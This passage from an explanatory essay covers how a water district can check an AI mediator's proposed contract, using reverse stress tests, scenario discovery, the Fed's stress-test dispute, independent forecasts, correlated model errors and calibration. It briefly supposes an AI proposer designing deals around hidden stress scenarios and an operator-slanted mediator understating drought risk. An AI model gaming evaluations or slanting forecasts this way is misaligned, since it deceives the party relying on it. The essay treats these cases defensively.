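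Finally, the district compares the loss with what it can afford. If it could cover $35 million from reserves and loans, the summary suggests it would survive two severe droughts in a row, but the contract would bankrupt it. The district then has a specific reason to ask for different terms, such as a limit on deliveries in a second dry year.

### Starting from an unbearable loss

A *reverse stress test* starts from a loss the party cannot survive and searches for events that would cause it. *Reverse Stress Testing*, a rule of the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, requires banks to find circumstances that would make their business plan unviable, assess how likely these are, and act to reduce the risk if it is too high. The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates describes a procedure in which a bank sets its failure points, then adjusts a scenario until the scenario reaches them. According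 to Zanders, a consultancy, the European Central Bank chose reverse stress testing for its 2026 exercise on geopolitical risk.

The district's search starts at $35 million. Two severe droughts in a row would reach that amount. One severe drought that kills the orchard trees, at a cost of $28 million, would also reach it if followed by two moderate droughts at $4 million each. A single severe drought could reach it too, if crop prices rose enough to make the water worth slightly more than twice the mediator's estimate. A drought across a whole region can push up the price of the crops that survive, which makes this last scenario more plausible.

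An ordinary list of scenarios might easily leave out the two moderate droughts, since neither is alarming by itself. The choice of failure point also matters, because a business can fail well before its capital or cash runs out, as ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, warns. The district might be in trouble as soon as its bank refused to renew a loan, which could happen at a loss far below $35 million.

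### Running a plan through thousands of futures

A person can work through perhaps twenty scenarios by hand. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper, David Groves and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, developed *robust decision making*, which uses a computer to work through thousands. Analysts choose a range for each uncertain factor and simulate a plan under many combinations of values. They look for what the failures have in common, revise the plan and run it again. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026), which compares several ways of handling uncertainty, lists as a strength that the method doesn't need input probabilities.

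"Thinking Inside the Box" (2010), by Benjamin Bryant and Lempert, describes *scenario discovery*, the search for common causes of failure. The usual algorithm, PRIM, starts with a box containing every simulated future. It repeatedly trims a thin slice from one side, each time picking the slice whose removal leaves the highest share of failures among the futures still in the box. The result is a short description, such as "rainfall at least 20% below average and crop prices at least 50% above it".

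Analysts judge a box by its coverage (the share of all failures that fall inside it) and its density (the share of futures inside it that are failures). Suppose a deal fails in 100 of 1,000 futures, and a box contains 90 futures, of which 80 are failures. The box's coverage is 80% and its density is 89%. A larger box usually has higher coverage but lower density.

PRIM can perform poorly when a model has many inputs and each simulation is slow. *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction* (Arzamasov, 2019) trained a statistical model on a small number of runs and used it to label many more futures, which reduced the simulations needed by 75% on average. Few contracts would need this, because a computer can calculate most of their payments almost instantly.

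One of the largest applications concerned the Colorado River. Under a 1922 compact, the upstream states must not cause the total flow past Lee Ferry, Arizona, to fall below 75 million acre-feet over any ten consecutive years. The compact's negotiators relied on records from an unusually wet period. In "Adapting to a Changing Colorado River" (2013), Groves and colleagues at RAND examined when the states might fail to meet this and other targets.

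A study of the Colorado River used 1,959 possible sequences of river flow up to 2060, drawn from historical records, tree rings and climate models. It combined these with six projections of water demand and two assumptions about reservoir operations, giving 23,508 futures. The upstream states tended to miss their target when the long-term flow averaged less than 13.8 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought averaged less than 11.2 million. Lake Mead, the main downstream reservoir, was in danger when the long-term average was below 15 million and an eight-year drought averaged below 13 million. The historical average is about 15 million, so the reservoir could run into trouble even without a much drier climate.

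Both descriptions combine a low average with a long drought, so a table of single-year states like the mediator's could not have included either one, however severe its worst row was.

The share of futures in which a plan fails is not the probability that it will fail, because some of the 23,508 futures are far more plausible than others. The test also covers only the factors that the analysts thought to vary. *The Battle of the Water Futures* (2025), which sets out a competition to plan a national water grid, argues that robust plans fall short when conditions move outside those the planners first considered. This is a reason to include a right to renegotiate in a long contract.

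### When the proposer knows the scenarios

A stress test loses much of its value if the proposer can design the deal around it. Suppose the district announces that it will test deals against one severe drought and against two in a row, and will refuse any deal that could cost it more than $35 million. The mediator then offers new terms without the right to postpone. Under these terms, the district would deliver nothing in a second consecutive severe drought but would give up more water in moderate droughts, so each of those would cost it $12 million instead of $4 million.

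A severe drought still costs $16 million. Two severe droughts in a row now cost only $14 million, because the district delivers nothing in the second year but still collects its fee. The deal passes both tests, yet three moderate droughts in a row would cost $36 million. As with the forgotten orchard trees, an honest search for the best terms could produce such a deal.

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, tests large banks every year against an imaginary recession. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, writes in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025) that in the late 2010s some banks deliberately bought "macro hedges", short-term contracts that paid out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession extremely unlikely, and they reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars.

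The contracts would have given little real protection, because the banks would have had to keep renewing them at prohibitive prices as a real recession approached. Barr says that supervisors eventually dealt with the problem. He doesn't name the banks, and he was arguing against publishing more about the tests, so the size of the effect is hard to check. But a bank could use the method with no secret information beyond a rough idea of the test scenario.

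### The dispute over the Federal Reserve's test

Since 2020, the test results have helped determine how much capital each large bank must hold to absorb losses. The Fed published each year's scenario before running the test, but not the full models it used to calculate losses. Bank trade associations sued in December 2024, demanding more disclosure and a chance to comment. In October 2025, the Fed proposed publishing the models' equations and coefficients and seeking public comment each year on the scenarios and any important model changes.

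The Federal Reserve (2026) finalized the changes on 30 September 2026. Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reports that the board voted 6–1 in favour. Barr voted against.

The Fed's staff set out the case for disclosure in a memo, *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2025). Outsiders could find mistakes in the models, banks could plan their capital with fewer surprises, and investors could judge banks' risks better. Disclosure would also make the Fed more accountable for a test that restricts what private companies can do. SIFMA (2026), a trade association, argues that administrative law requires the Fed to seek public comment.

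The staff conceded that disclosure might encourage banks to use the same models and might delay changes while risks built up in areas where the test is lenient. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, goes much further. He expects banks to move into assets whose risks the models understate, temporarily rearrange their balance sheets and invest less in managing risk themselves. He also points out that the Fed cannot take back the details once it has published them.

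Barr's other main concern is that each round of comments will weaken the test, because banks will object to assumptions that raise their capital requirements and keep quiet about those that are too lenient. The first round partly fits this prediction. FindKnowDo's *Associations Ask Fed to Recalibrate "Overly Severe" 2026 Stress Test Scenarios* describes a letter in which six trade associations called parts of the proposed scenario implausible, whereas Barr considered it mild compared with earlier ones. But the Federal Reserve (2026) kept the final scenario largely unchanged, with unemployment rising to 10% and house prices falling by about 30%. One round is too little evidence to settle whether comments will weaken the test over time.

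Some of the Fed's changes may limit gaming. Under the 2025 proposal, the test would use banks' balance sheets from 30 September, and the Fed would release the draft scenarios around 15 October. A bank could then no longer adjust its balance sheet to that year's scenarios, although it could still learn from the published models. The final rules also subject banks with large trading books to two market shocks a year and count the larger loss, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*.

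The case for secrecy is stronger in the water deal than in the Fed's stress test. A bank cannot opt out of the Fed's test, so it has a claim to know the rules and challenge them. The district can turn down any offer, so it does not owe the mediator an explanation of its test. The district still needs someone to check its scenarios for mistakes, but it can ask a hydrologist or an accountant instead of the proposer.

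The district can borrow the Fed's idea about timing by getting the mediator's final terms in writing before it reveals any scenarios. If the deal fails and the mediator revises it, the district should add new scenarios, because the mediator can learn something about the old ones even from a bare "no". An AI proposer that can submit hundreds of revisions would learn a great deal this way. Keeping the scenarios secret also means the mediator cannot design around a danger it doesn't know about. The district can reduce this problem by telling the mediator the largest loss the district could bear, but not which events it will test. A contractual cap on losses at that amount would be harder to get around.

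### Scenarios written by AI

Forethought has sketched a tool that would let people explore possible futures on demand, but has not reported testing it. Such a tool would appeal to a small district that cannot pay for a week of expert workshops, but there is limited evidence that AI widens the range of scenarios.

Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Polyscene*, note that workshops usually produce three to five scenarios and may favour familiar futures. Their program, which is not a language model, takes a formal description of the actors and possible events, then finds every distinct outcome it can reach within a set number of events.

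In one test, the program started from relations among six countries on 1 January 2021 and allowed up to five events. Across the eight scenarios it produced, five of the 15 pairs of countries went to war, including all three pairs that actually did so by the start of 2026. In a study of shipping through the Suez Canal, it found both the blockage of March 2021 and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but missed the factory stoppages of January 2024. The program covered a somewhat wider range of scenarios than a typical workshop does. But the researchers wrote it after these events, so hindsight may have influenced what they included. Such a program would also miss the death of the district's orchard trees unless somebody had entered the fact that droughts can kill trees.

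Language models don't need a formal description, but they may be poor at deciding how bad things could get. In *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline*, Soleimani (2025) had two small language models write recession scenarios for the G7 countries, 2,420 of which passed basic checks. The scenarios' severity came mainly from the prompt. When Soleimani removed the suggested ranges, the recessions from the newer model, GPT-5.6-luna, a 2026 model added in an update to the paper, became 1.6 percentage points milder. The severity of the story was also only weakly related to the severity of the numbers, so a frightening description could accompany a modest downturn.

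Soleimani concludes that people should set the severity and use the models to suggest how a crisis might unfold and which industries it would hit. Larger models may do better. The study didn't test whether the models identified dangers that human planners had missed, which is what matters most to the district.

Using many scenarios doesn't settle that question either. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) generated questions to test the rules that developers write for their AI systems, and counted about 300,000 sufficiently different from one another. Even many distinct questions can all miss the same thing. No published study seems to have measured whether a language model can find states that the proposer of a contingent deal left out.

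Until somebody does, the district could give a language model the contract and ask which events would make each clause expensive. The district should set the severity of those events from local records and engineers' estimates, and calculate the losses separately. It should not use the proposer's own model for this, since that model has already left out the missing states once.

### Possible losses and expected value

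A stress test shows how much a party could lose, but not whether the deal is worth taking. The Fed similarly warns that its own scenarios are not forecasts. Nearly every useful deal loses money in some possible future, and a party that refused all such deals would still face its existing risks.

For the district, the answer depends partly on whether dry years come in clusters. Suppose the contract lasts ten years and the mediator is right that 5% of years bring a severe drought. If each year is independent of the last, the chance of at least two severe droughts in a row is about 2%. If 30% of severe droughts are followed by another the next year, the chance is about 10%, even though the yearly figure is still 5%. The stress test gives the same $51.5 million loss in both cases. The district needs evidence about the river's past and likely future to judge which case is closer to the truth.

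## Independent forecasts and their shared errors

The district can estimate how often severe droughts come, and whether they cluster, without relying on the mediator, because these are facts about the river. An *independent forecast* is one whose errors do not come from the proposer or from sources the proposer shares or influences. The district could count past droughts, hire forecasters, look for a betting market or ask another AI model. These sources differ in cost and accuracy, and some are likely to repeat the mediator's mistakes.

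### Base rates from similar cases

The easiest independent forecast to obtain is usually a *base rate*, the frequency of an event in similar past cases. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in 1979 that planners make forecasting errors because they concentrate on the details of their own project and ignore how similar ones turned out. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, developed their remedy into a procedure called *reference class forecasting*. The forecaster picks a class of similar past projects, measures how far their results differed from the forecasts, and corrects the new forecast by the same proportion.

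Flyvbjerg's evidence concerns forecasts by the promoters of railways, bridges and roads, who are in much the same position as a proposer. In "Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects: Error or Lie?" (2002), he, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl examined 258 transport projects. Nearly nine in ten cost more than estimated. The average overrun was 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. In 2005 the same researchers compared forecast and actual traffic for 210 projects. On average, new railways carried about half as many passengers as forecast. Half of the road forecasts were wrong by more than 20%, but those errors went in both directions.

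"From Nobel Prize to Project Management" (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes the first official use of the method. The promoters of a tram line in Edinburgh estimated its cost at £320 million, a base estimate of £255 million plus an allowance for surprises. Consultants then found that half of the earlier rail projects they examined had exceeded their base estimates by more than 40%, and a fifth by more than 57%. The tram line therefore needed a budget of £357 million for an even chance of staying within it, and £400 million for a four-in-five chance.

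Researchers disagree about why such forecasts are wrong. The 2002 paper concluded that promoters lie to get projects approved, because the errors favoured approval and had not shrunk in 70 years, whereas honest forecasters would have learned from them. Flyvbjerg later attributed more of the error to honest optimism. Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui replied in 2018 that the size of an overrun depends on which early estimate is used, and that projects often cost more because their owners add to them. Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau suggested in 2013 that overruns may occur without either lies or optimism. Governments tend to build the projects with the best forecasts, so the optimizer's curse would produce overruns even if the forecasts for all proposed projects were unbiased.

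The correction works the same way whichever explanation is right, as long as the proposer doesn't react to it. But a dishonest promoter who expects the government to add 57% can submit a lower base estimate.

Choosing the reference class is harder. Suppose the district has 75 years of reservoir records, with four severe droughts, all in the last 40 years. The full record gives a rate of 5.3% a year, and the last 40 years give 10%. If moderate droughts occur in 10% of years, the district gains from the deal only if severe ones occur in fewer than 7.8% of years, so the choice of period determines whether it should sign. A recent period may resemble the future more closely but contains fewer cases. Even the full record has only four severe droughts, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1.5% to 13% a year.

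The district could add the records of neighbouring rivers, but ten rivers provide much less information than ten times as many years of records for one river, because a regional drought dries up several rivers at once. Historical records also can't reflect a change that has just begun, such as a new upstream dam.

The mediator can't change public records, but it can suggest a reference class that favours its deal. So the district should write down which rivers and years it considers relevant before it counts the droughts or hears the mediator's suggestion. If it can't choose between two reasonable classes, it can use the two results as the ends of a range.

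### Human forecasters

People can adjust a base rate for what has changed. The best-studied forecasters are *superforecasters*, the name psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers gave to the most accurate participants in forecasting tournaments they ran from 2011. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study in which superforecasters were as good at telling which events would happen 300 days in advance as ordinary forecasters were 60 days in advance. It also reports that a forecast from them can cost more than $10,000 and take a week. That is affordable for a water contract worth $2 million a year, but not for most catering contracts.

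Researchers often measure the accuracy of forecasts with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In July 2024, 39 superforecasters answered questions for ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares people with AI systems. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, reports that the superforecasters scored 0.083 on the 57 questions from prediction markets that have since been settled, while the market prices scored 0.100.

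Superforecasters are generalists, so the district would probably want a hydrologist too. The hydrologist knows far more about the river but may never have had their probability forecasts scored for accuracy. If the district hires both, it can ask each for a written forecast before they talk to each other.

A proposer can influence human forecasters by supplying their background material. It can also influence them unintentionally, because many now use AI for research and may consult the model the mediator runs on. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for this effect on Metaculus, a forecasting website, using 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The site's forecasts moved towards what language models would have predicted, but they were also moving towards the truth, which accounted for the shift. The test was weak, with only a 23% chance of detecting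 an effect as large as the one it estimated, and it covered only the first few months after the launch. A party that hires forecasters should ask which AI tools they use.

### Prediction markets

On a *prediction market*, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 8 cents suggests a probability of about 8%. Prices are free to look up. Dominus calculated a Brier score of 0.077 for market prices on 3,175 questions, and 0.084 for prices ten days earlier. Many of these questions were easy, though. About half of the forecasts in the data were on questions whose price was already within five cents of $0 or $1.

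The main limitation of prediction markets is their coverage. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, markets cover only a small sample of questions of general interest, and traders exploit ambiguous rules for settling them. A district might find a market on a national drought but not on its own reservoir. The district could pay to set one up, but a market with few traders is easy to manipulate.

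Many small markets run on an automatic trader that sets prices with a logarithmic formula. Someone who moves the price from p to q earns

w ln(q / p) if the event happens, and w ln((1 − q) / (1 − p)) if it doesn't,

where w is the amount of money behind the automatic trader. Suppose w is $1,000 and the price correctly puts a severe drought at 10%. A mediator that pushes the price down to 5% loses $693 if the drought comes and gains $54 if it doesn't, for an expected loss of about $21. Anyone who earns a fee from a $2 million contract could afford that many times over.

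When someone distorts a market price, other traders who notice can profit by pushing it back. In a 2006 laboratory experiment, Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter paid some traders to distort prices, and the prices stayed as accurate as before. But when Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi made random trades in 817 real markets for "How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?" (2025), they could still see the effects 60 days later, although these had partly faded. Markets with more traders were harder to move. A heavily traded price is therefore reasonable evidence, but the price in a market set up for one deal may reflect whoever traded last.

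Market prices are also becoming less independent of AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that AI use is spreading quickly on Kalshi and Polymarket, two large prediction markets. A founder of Preseen, a forecasting company, expects AI systems to dominate these markets soon. He has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, checking an AI proposer's forecasts against market prices will increasingly mean checking them against the forecasts of other AI systems.

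### How well AI systems forecast

Until recently, the best human forecasters were clearly more accurate than AI systems. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model in its sample and 0.081 for superforecasters. Professional forecasters were still ahead when Metaculus (2026) launched its benchmark in February, though Metaculus projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027.

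By July 2026 AI systems had nearly closed the gap with superforecasters on ForecastBench. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* lists several systems whose accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. If the best of these, from Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. The figure for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind was about 15%. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets.

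On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. According to Hindustan Times, the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 building it. FutureSearch, whose system came fifth, sells forecasts for a few dollars each and delivers them in about ten minutes. Astral Codex Ten estimates that ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind these specialized systems.

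AI forecasts are therefore cheap enough to use in checking almost any deal, and on some questions they are as accurate as those of the best human forecasters. Their accuracy on the district's questions is less certain.

#### What the tests leave out

ForecastBench compares current AI systems with human forecasts from July 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in that round worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, but the Forecasting Research Institute also acknowledges that the ForecastBench comparison becomes less reliable over time and has announced a new human round for autumn 2026. The Metaculus Cup used live human competitors, but they weren't necessarily the best in the world.

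Many systems also see the market price before they forecast. Good Judgment points out that one model's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. Dominus found that 442 of 527 ForecastBench entries did significantly worse than repeating the price would have. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters seemed to beat the price, and neither passed a stricter test that allows for 527 comparisons.

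The benchmark's operators ran their own basic models with and without the market price. On a scale where a constant forecast of 50% earns 50 points, the models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Using the market price as the forecast would have earned 70.9. That should worry the district, because no market prices its droughts. However, the basic models had no search tools, and a drought forecast is more like ForecastBench's other kind of question, which draws on long series of economic and other data. AI systems do best on those questions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, explains that an AI system can do a week's research in half an hour and base almost every step on historical frequencies. It also notes that such systems are sometimes overconfident or misapply probability.

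Tests on past events can also leak the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking a model in 2025 to forecast, as if it were 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could be known in 2025 only if it was "no". At least 3.8% of the questions in one widely cited test needed no forecasting for a similar reason. Search engines also leak answers, because they show pages with the wrong date or rank old pages by what later became important.

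The model's training data may also include the outcome. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) illustrates this with central bank statements. A model trained on later commentary can use the fact that inflation rose after 2021, so it doesn't need to infer this from what the bank said at the time. ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup avoid these leaks by asking about events that haven't happened yet. A company selling forecasts may quote results from tests that have these leaks, and so may a proposer that claims its drought model would have predicted the last three droughts.

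The questions that matter most for a long contract are the hardest to test. The cup's questions covered about four months, while the water deal lasts ten years. The district also needs a *conditional* forecast, such as the chance of a second severe drought if the first one happens. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year ago and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute thought that AI was still behind the top superforecasters on such questions, and they were preparing a new test.

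A net payoff is harder still, because nobody will observe what the district would have earned without the deal. Astral Codex Ten describes one way to study such questions, in which AI systems forecast a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens, which they can't do with a river.

### Why several models are not several opinions

AI forecasts cost little, so the district could get forecasts from ten models and average them. If the models' errors were independent, averaging would cut the variance of the error to a tenth. But the models learned from much of the same text and tend to make the same mistakes.

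Suppose that each of k forecasts has an error with variance σ², and that every pair of errors has a correlation of r. The variance of the average is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

(kσ² + k(k − 1)rσ²) / k² = σ² × (r + (1 − r) / k).

As k grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the first doesn't change. The average is as precise as an average of k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent forecasts. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces this effective number to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey samples.

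| Error correlation | 3 models | 10 models | 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

At a correlation of 0.6, ten models are about as informative as 1.6 independent ones, and adding another ninety makes almost no difference. The formula also assumes that the errors average out to zero. If every model overestimates the probability of drought by three percentage points, the average will also be three points too high.

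*Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examines a project that combined 28 models from different teams to forecast COVID-19 cases. If the models' errors had been independent and unbiased, combining them should have brought an improvement of 97%. The actual improvement was 34%, because the errors were highly correlated and most of the models were probably biased as well.

#### How correlated language models are

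Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made the largest measurement, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They counted how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. These percentages are rates of agreement, so they can't be used as values of r in the formula.

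In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and the researchers compared these ratings with their own. Two models of average accuracy from different companies had errors that correlated at about 0.65. By the formula, ten such models would be worth about 1.5 independent ones.

Sharing a developer raised the rate of agreement by about seven percentage points on the larger leaderboard and two on the smaller one, and had no clear effect in the résumé test. Sharing a basic architecture raised it by about eight points on the larger leaderboard, the only one with data on this. Choosing a model from another company therefore reduces agreement, but most of it remains. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so the best models to consult may be the least independent.

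*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern in legal questions. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote couldn't identify which model was right.

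Spiro measured forecasts directly by asking three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for probabilities on 568 Metaculus questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, which would make the three about as informative as 1.2 independent forecasts. This figure overstates the problem because he defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two perfect forecasters would both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, so their errors would always be identical and have a correlation of 1. The correlation of avoidable errors is probably lower, but nobody can measure it without knowing the true probabilities. Spiro also found that all three models overestimated how often the answer would be "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts would not remove this shared bias.

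#### Choosing models that differ

In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) asked which models a forecaster should combine. They work at Mantic, which sells AI forecasts. Using 113 questions from a 2025 tournament, they tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among five models. The best combination took two forecasts from a model they had trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

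Grok 4 was only the third most accurate by itself, but its forecasts differed most from those of the other standard models. Leaving it out lowered the combined score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where perfect foresight gets 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1 point, because each could largely replace the other. The researchers picked the best of 101 combinations on the same questions they used to score it, so the gain is probably somewhat inflated, and they gave no margins of error. Newer models have also replaced these. But a slightly less accurate forecaster with different errors can still add more than another copy of the best one, because that follows from the formula.

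The district would probably benefit most from forecasts based on different evidence. Two models given the same summary of the river's history will share its errors. Forecasts from a model given raw gauge readings, a hydrologist who has walked the riverbed and a count of past droughts are less likely to all be wrong at once. Human forecasts are not fully independent of models' forecasts either. Astral Codex Ten reports that top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress year after year.

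The value of a second forecast also depends on the kind of error the district is looking for. Suppose the operator has instructed the mediator to play down droughts. Another copy of the same model, given neutral instructions and no information about the deal, might well give a higher figure and reveal the slant. But if the model makes an honest underestimate because of something in its training data, the second copy will probably give a similar figure, and another company's model may too. Agreement between AI systems is therefore better evidence of honesty than of accuracy, and it isn't good evidence of honesty if the slant came from training that both copies share.

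This problem could grow as forecasts become easier to get. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) proposes a service that would answer questions about the future as easily as a search engine and as accurately as a superforecaster. Such a service would help a small district a great deal. But if the district, the city and the mediator all used it, the district would learn nothing new from seeing that their forecasts matched.

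### Checking a forecast against itself

The district can also test the mediator's forecast without any outside source, because the probabilities of related events must fit together. For example, the chance that an event happens and the chance that it doesn't must add up to 100%. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested models on ten such rules and measured each violation by how much money a trader could be sure of making from it. If a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning an election, a trader can sell it a ticket on each party for 60 cents, with each ticket paying $1 if that party wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1.

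In the water deal, the district could ask the mediator three questions in separate conversations, so that the mediator can't adjust its later answers to match the earlier ones. Suppose the mediator gives a 5% chance of a severe drought next year, a 30% chance of another the year after if the first happens, and a 0.3% chance of severe droughts in both years. The first two answers imply a 5% × 30% = 1.5% chance of both, five times the third answer, so at least one of the three must be wrong. The mediator may have assumed in its third answer that droughts in different years are independent (5% × 5% is about 0.3%). The deal's price may rest on the same assumption, which matters because two severe droughts in a row would cost the district $51.5 million.

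Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent models also tended to forecast more accurately. Consistency with the rule in this example, which links a conditional probability to the probability of both events, was among the best indicators of accuracy, with a correlation of 0.69 to 0.92 depending on the questions and the measure. Other rules were much less informative. For the rule that the probabilities of "yes" and "no" must add up to 100%, the correlation was about 0.6 on one set of questions and negative on the other. The study compared only a few models, and better models may simply be better at both tasks. The models tested were also often inconsistent, and newer ones are probably less so.

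A consistent forecast can still be badly wrong. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything obeys several of the consistency rules. The researchers also built a system that adjusted its answers to make them more consistent, but the adjustments did not reliably make them more accurate. A dishonest proposer could build a complete and consistent model of a river in which droughts are half as frequent as they really are. Passing the checks is therefore weak evidence that the numbers are right, though a violation is still a reason to ask more questions.

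### Comparing the forecasts

The district should record its own estimate before it opens the mediator's, because people tend to stay close to the first number they see. The record should include a range, the evidence and the exact event being forecast. The district should then get at least one independent forecast from an outside expert or model, without sharing the mediator's probabilities or explanation, since either could carry the mediator's errors into the answer.

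The event being forecast needs the most care. The mediator's 5% might refer to years of very low rainfall, while the contract requires deliveries whenever the reservoir falls below a certain level. The reservoir can also fall because upstream users take more water, so the 5% could be accurate for low rainfall but wrong for the chance that deliveries are required.

The district should compare the numbers only after that. It can leave a difference between 5% and 6% unresolved for now, because it gains at either figure. A difference between 5% and 10% reverses the decision, so the district should find out which assumption causes it.

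Suppose the district took its 10% from the last 40 years of records, while the mediator used all 75. Both records contain the same four droughts, all in the last 40 years, so the district and the mediator disagree only about whether the earlier years are still representative of the river. Four droughts scattered at random over 75 years would all fall in the last 40 about 8% of the time, so chance is a possible but not very likely explanation. A hydrologist can investigate whether the climate or upstream water use has changed since the earlier years, which is much easier than judging whether 5% or 10% sounds right.

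Averaging the two figures would be quicker, and averages of honest forecasts are often more accurate than most of the individual forecasts. But averaging would give the mediator a lot of influence. The average of 5% and 10% is 7.5%, just below the district's limit of 7.8%. A mediator that expected the district to average could report 3% and lower the result to 6.5%.

One could object that this procedure favours the district's own guess over a better forecast. The mediator may have studied more rivers, read more climate research and run better models than any hydrologist the district could hire. If both forecasts are honest and their errors are independent, the right weights depend on their precision. Suppose the mediator is typically wrong by one percentage point and the district by three. The mediator's figure should then get nine times the weight, which makes the best combined estimate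 5.5%. A district that insisted on its own 10% would turn down a good deal. This objection is stronger now that AI systems match the best human forecasters on some tests.

But the gap between the two figures could arise because the mediator is better informed or because the mediator is less honest. The district can learn more by asking for evidence that someone else could check. If the mediator says that the recent droughts came from a dam that has since been removed, the district can confirm this in an afternoon, and should then move most of the way from its own records' figure of 10% to the mediator's 5%. If the mediator offers only a longer argument, or refers to a model that outsiders can't examine, the district has little reason to move. It can still avoid settling the question by asking the city to pay on delivery instead of paying a fixed fee, since the district would then gain at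 either figure if the proposal's payoff estimates are right.

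## Testing the proposer's record and models

The district could also judge the mediator by its record. If a thousand of the mediator's past forecasts have proved accurate, the district might trust the next one without examining the reasoning behind it. Statisticians and economists have studied when such trust is justified, usually with a weather forecaster as the example. Their results are mathematical, so they hold for both AI and human forecasters, but nobody seems to have applied them to an AI system that proposes deals.

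### Calibration

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events it calls 20% likely happen about one time in five, and likewise for every other probability it uses. To check this, a client sorts past forecasts into groups by their stated probability and sees how often the event happened in each group. The *calibration score* is the average difference, weighted by the size of each group:

K = Σ (n(d) / T) × |a(d) − d|,

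where T is the number of forecasts, n(d) is the number that gave probability d, and a(d) is how often the event then happened. A score of zero is perfect.

*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) compares three forecasters over ten days. Each day's weather has an 80% chance of being the same as the day before, so the truthful forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. The table adds each forecaster's Brier score, for which lower is also better.

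| Forecaster | Higher forecast | Lower forecast | Calibration score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 80%, rain on 4 of 5 days | 20%, rain on 1 of 5 days | 0 | 0.16 |
| Vague | 60%, rain on 3 of 5 days | 40%, rain on 2 of 5 days | 0 | 0.24 |
| Overconfident | 100%, rain on 4 of 5 days | 0%, rain on 1 of 5 days | 0.2 | 0.20 |

The vague forecaster is as well calibrated as the truthful one, although its forecasts are less useful. The Brier score distinguishes between them, but it has no natural pass mark. A score of 0.24 could come from a poor forecaster of predictable weather or a perfect forecaster of nearly random weather.

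### How an ignorant forecaster can pass

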